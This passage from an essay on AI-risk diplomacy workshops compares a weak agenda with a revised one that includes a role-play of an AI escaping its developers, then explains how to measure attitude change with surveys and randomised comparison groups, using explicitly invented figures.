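| Day 2, morning | A scientist lectures on catastrophic risk, with ten minutes for questions | Participants act out the first 48 hours after an AI system escapes from a company in an invented country |
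| Day 2, afternoon | The two largest delegations negotiate a joint statement | Participants list what each country could do on its own and what needs cooperation, then write a readout and hold a debrief |

Under the weak agenda, participants spend a day on what AI can do and who is ahead before they hear about catastrophe. They then have almost no time to ask questions about the danger before they start bargaining. The agenda is still an understandable choice, because the demonstrations would interest people, the military panel would attract officials, and the organisers could show their funder a joint statement.

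The revised agenda introduces AI's power through a particular accident, so participants hear about the power and the danger together. The role-play follows the precedent from Thailand, but the company is in an invented country so that nobody has to defend their own. The auditing session covers something people can do about the risk and mostly avoids technical details. In the debrief, the facilitator asks what participants now believe about the other side's AI and what they heard that made them believe it.

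This version would probably produce less enthusiasm for racing, though that is a guess based on the mechanisms and precedents. But some officials may decline to come because it has no session on military competition, and a vivid story of an AI system outwitting its developers could impress people as much as a demonstration would.

### Measuring what changed

To find out what the meeting did, an outside researcher could ask all 20 participants the same three questions a week before it, on the last day, and six months later:

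1. How likely is it that AI will outperform experts at most intellectual work within ten years?
2. If that happens, how likely is it to cause a catastrophe?
3. On a scale from 0 to 10, how much do you agree that your country should build more powerful AI faster, even if that means fewer safety checks?

The first question measures belief in AI's power, the second belief in its danger, and the third support for racing. The second starts with "if" to keep the first two beliefs separate, because mixing them was a problem with Hoes and Gilardi's questions.

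The answers are more useful together. If a participant's belief in AI's power and support for racing both rise, but their belief in its danger doesn't, this looks like capabilities enthusiasm. If all three rise, the participant may be afraid of what a rival will build. A fourth question, about whether rivals would hold back if the participant's own country did, would help check this.

The researcher should look at individual answers as well as averages. Even then, a researcher who studies only one meeting can miss the effect. If one participant in 50 reacts to such a meeting by wanting to race to build AI, about two-thirds of meetings with 20 people will include no one who reacts that way.

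Rouhana warns that questionnaires intrude on a workshop, alert participants to what the researcher cares about, and make some people feel like experimental subjects. The researcher could hide the important questions in a longer survey about AI and use code numbers instead of names. Some participants may still give their government's official answer, so at six months it would help to ask what they have done since the workshop, such as proposing a safety rule or asking for a larger computing budget, and to read what they have published.

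### What a comparison group adds

Suppose the researcher also surveys 20 similar people who did not attend, and gets these invented average answers:

| Question | Group | Before | Last day | Six months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will be this powerful | Attended | 50% | 65% | 62% |
| | Did not attend | 50% | 51% | 60% |
| If so, it will cause a catastrophe | Attended | 15% | 25% | 18% |
| | Did not attend | 15% | 15% | 17% |
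| Support for racing (0 to 10) | Attended | 5.0 | 4.6 | 5.8 |
| | Did not attend | 5.0 | 5.1 | 5.9 |

After six months, participants are more convinced of AI's power, only slightly more worried about catastrophe, and 0.8 points more supportive of racing. But support for racing also rose by 0.9 points among people who stayed at home, perhaps because a rival country released an impressive model in the fourth month. The meeting itself seems to have made participants more cautious for a while before most of the effect wore off. Someone who saw only the participants' answers would probably conclude that the meeting had backfired.

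Rouhana describes a study by Bargal and Bar that compared Arab and Jewish high school students who attended workshops between 1984 and 1988 with students who did not. Attitudes improved in some years and got worse in others. The researchers concluded that major political events might explain the changes better than the workshops did. They also thought their questionnaires had missed some of what the students learned, and recommended adding other methods, such as interviews.

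The best way to form a comparison group would be to find 40 suitable people who want to attend, choose 20 of them at random, and invite the others to a second meeting after the six-month survey. This would ease one of the ethical objections Rouhana raises, because nobody would miss out permanently. The researcher should draw separately from each country and from people who build AI, so that both groups have the same mix. Random selection would be difficult with very senior people, who may be free only on certain dates or refuse to let chance decide. Those who attend first may also tell the others what they heard.

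Twenty people in each group is still very few. If individual changes in support for racing have a standard deviation of 2 points, the estimated effect of one meeting could easily be wrong by about 1.3 points in either direction. Combining ten such meetings would reduce the likely error to about 0.4 points, or somewhat more because participants in the same meeting influence each other.

With that many meetings, organisers could also start to test their own advice. They would have to vary the agenda between meetings, since everyone in a room hears the same discussion. They could do this without running a meeting they expected to do harm. For example, half of the meetings could include a session on accidents with military AI, and the other half a session of the same length on accidents with civilian AI.
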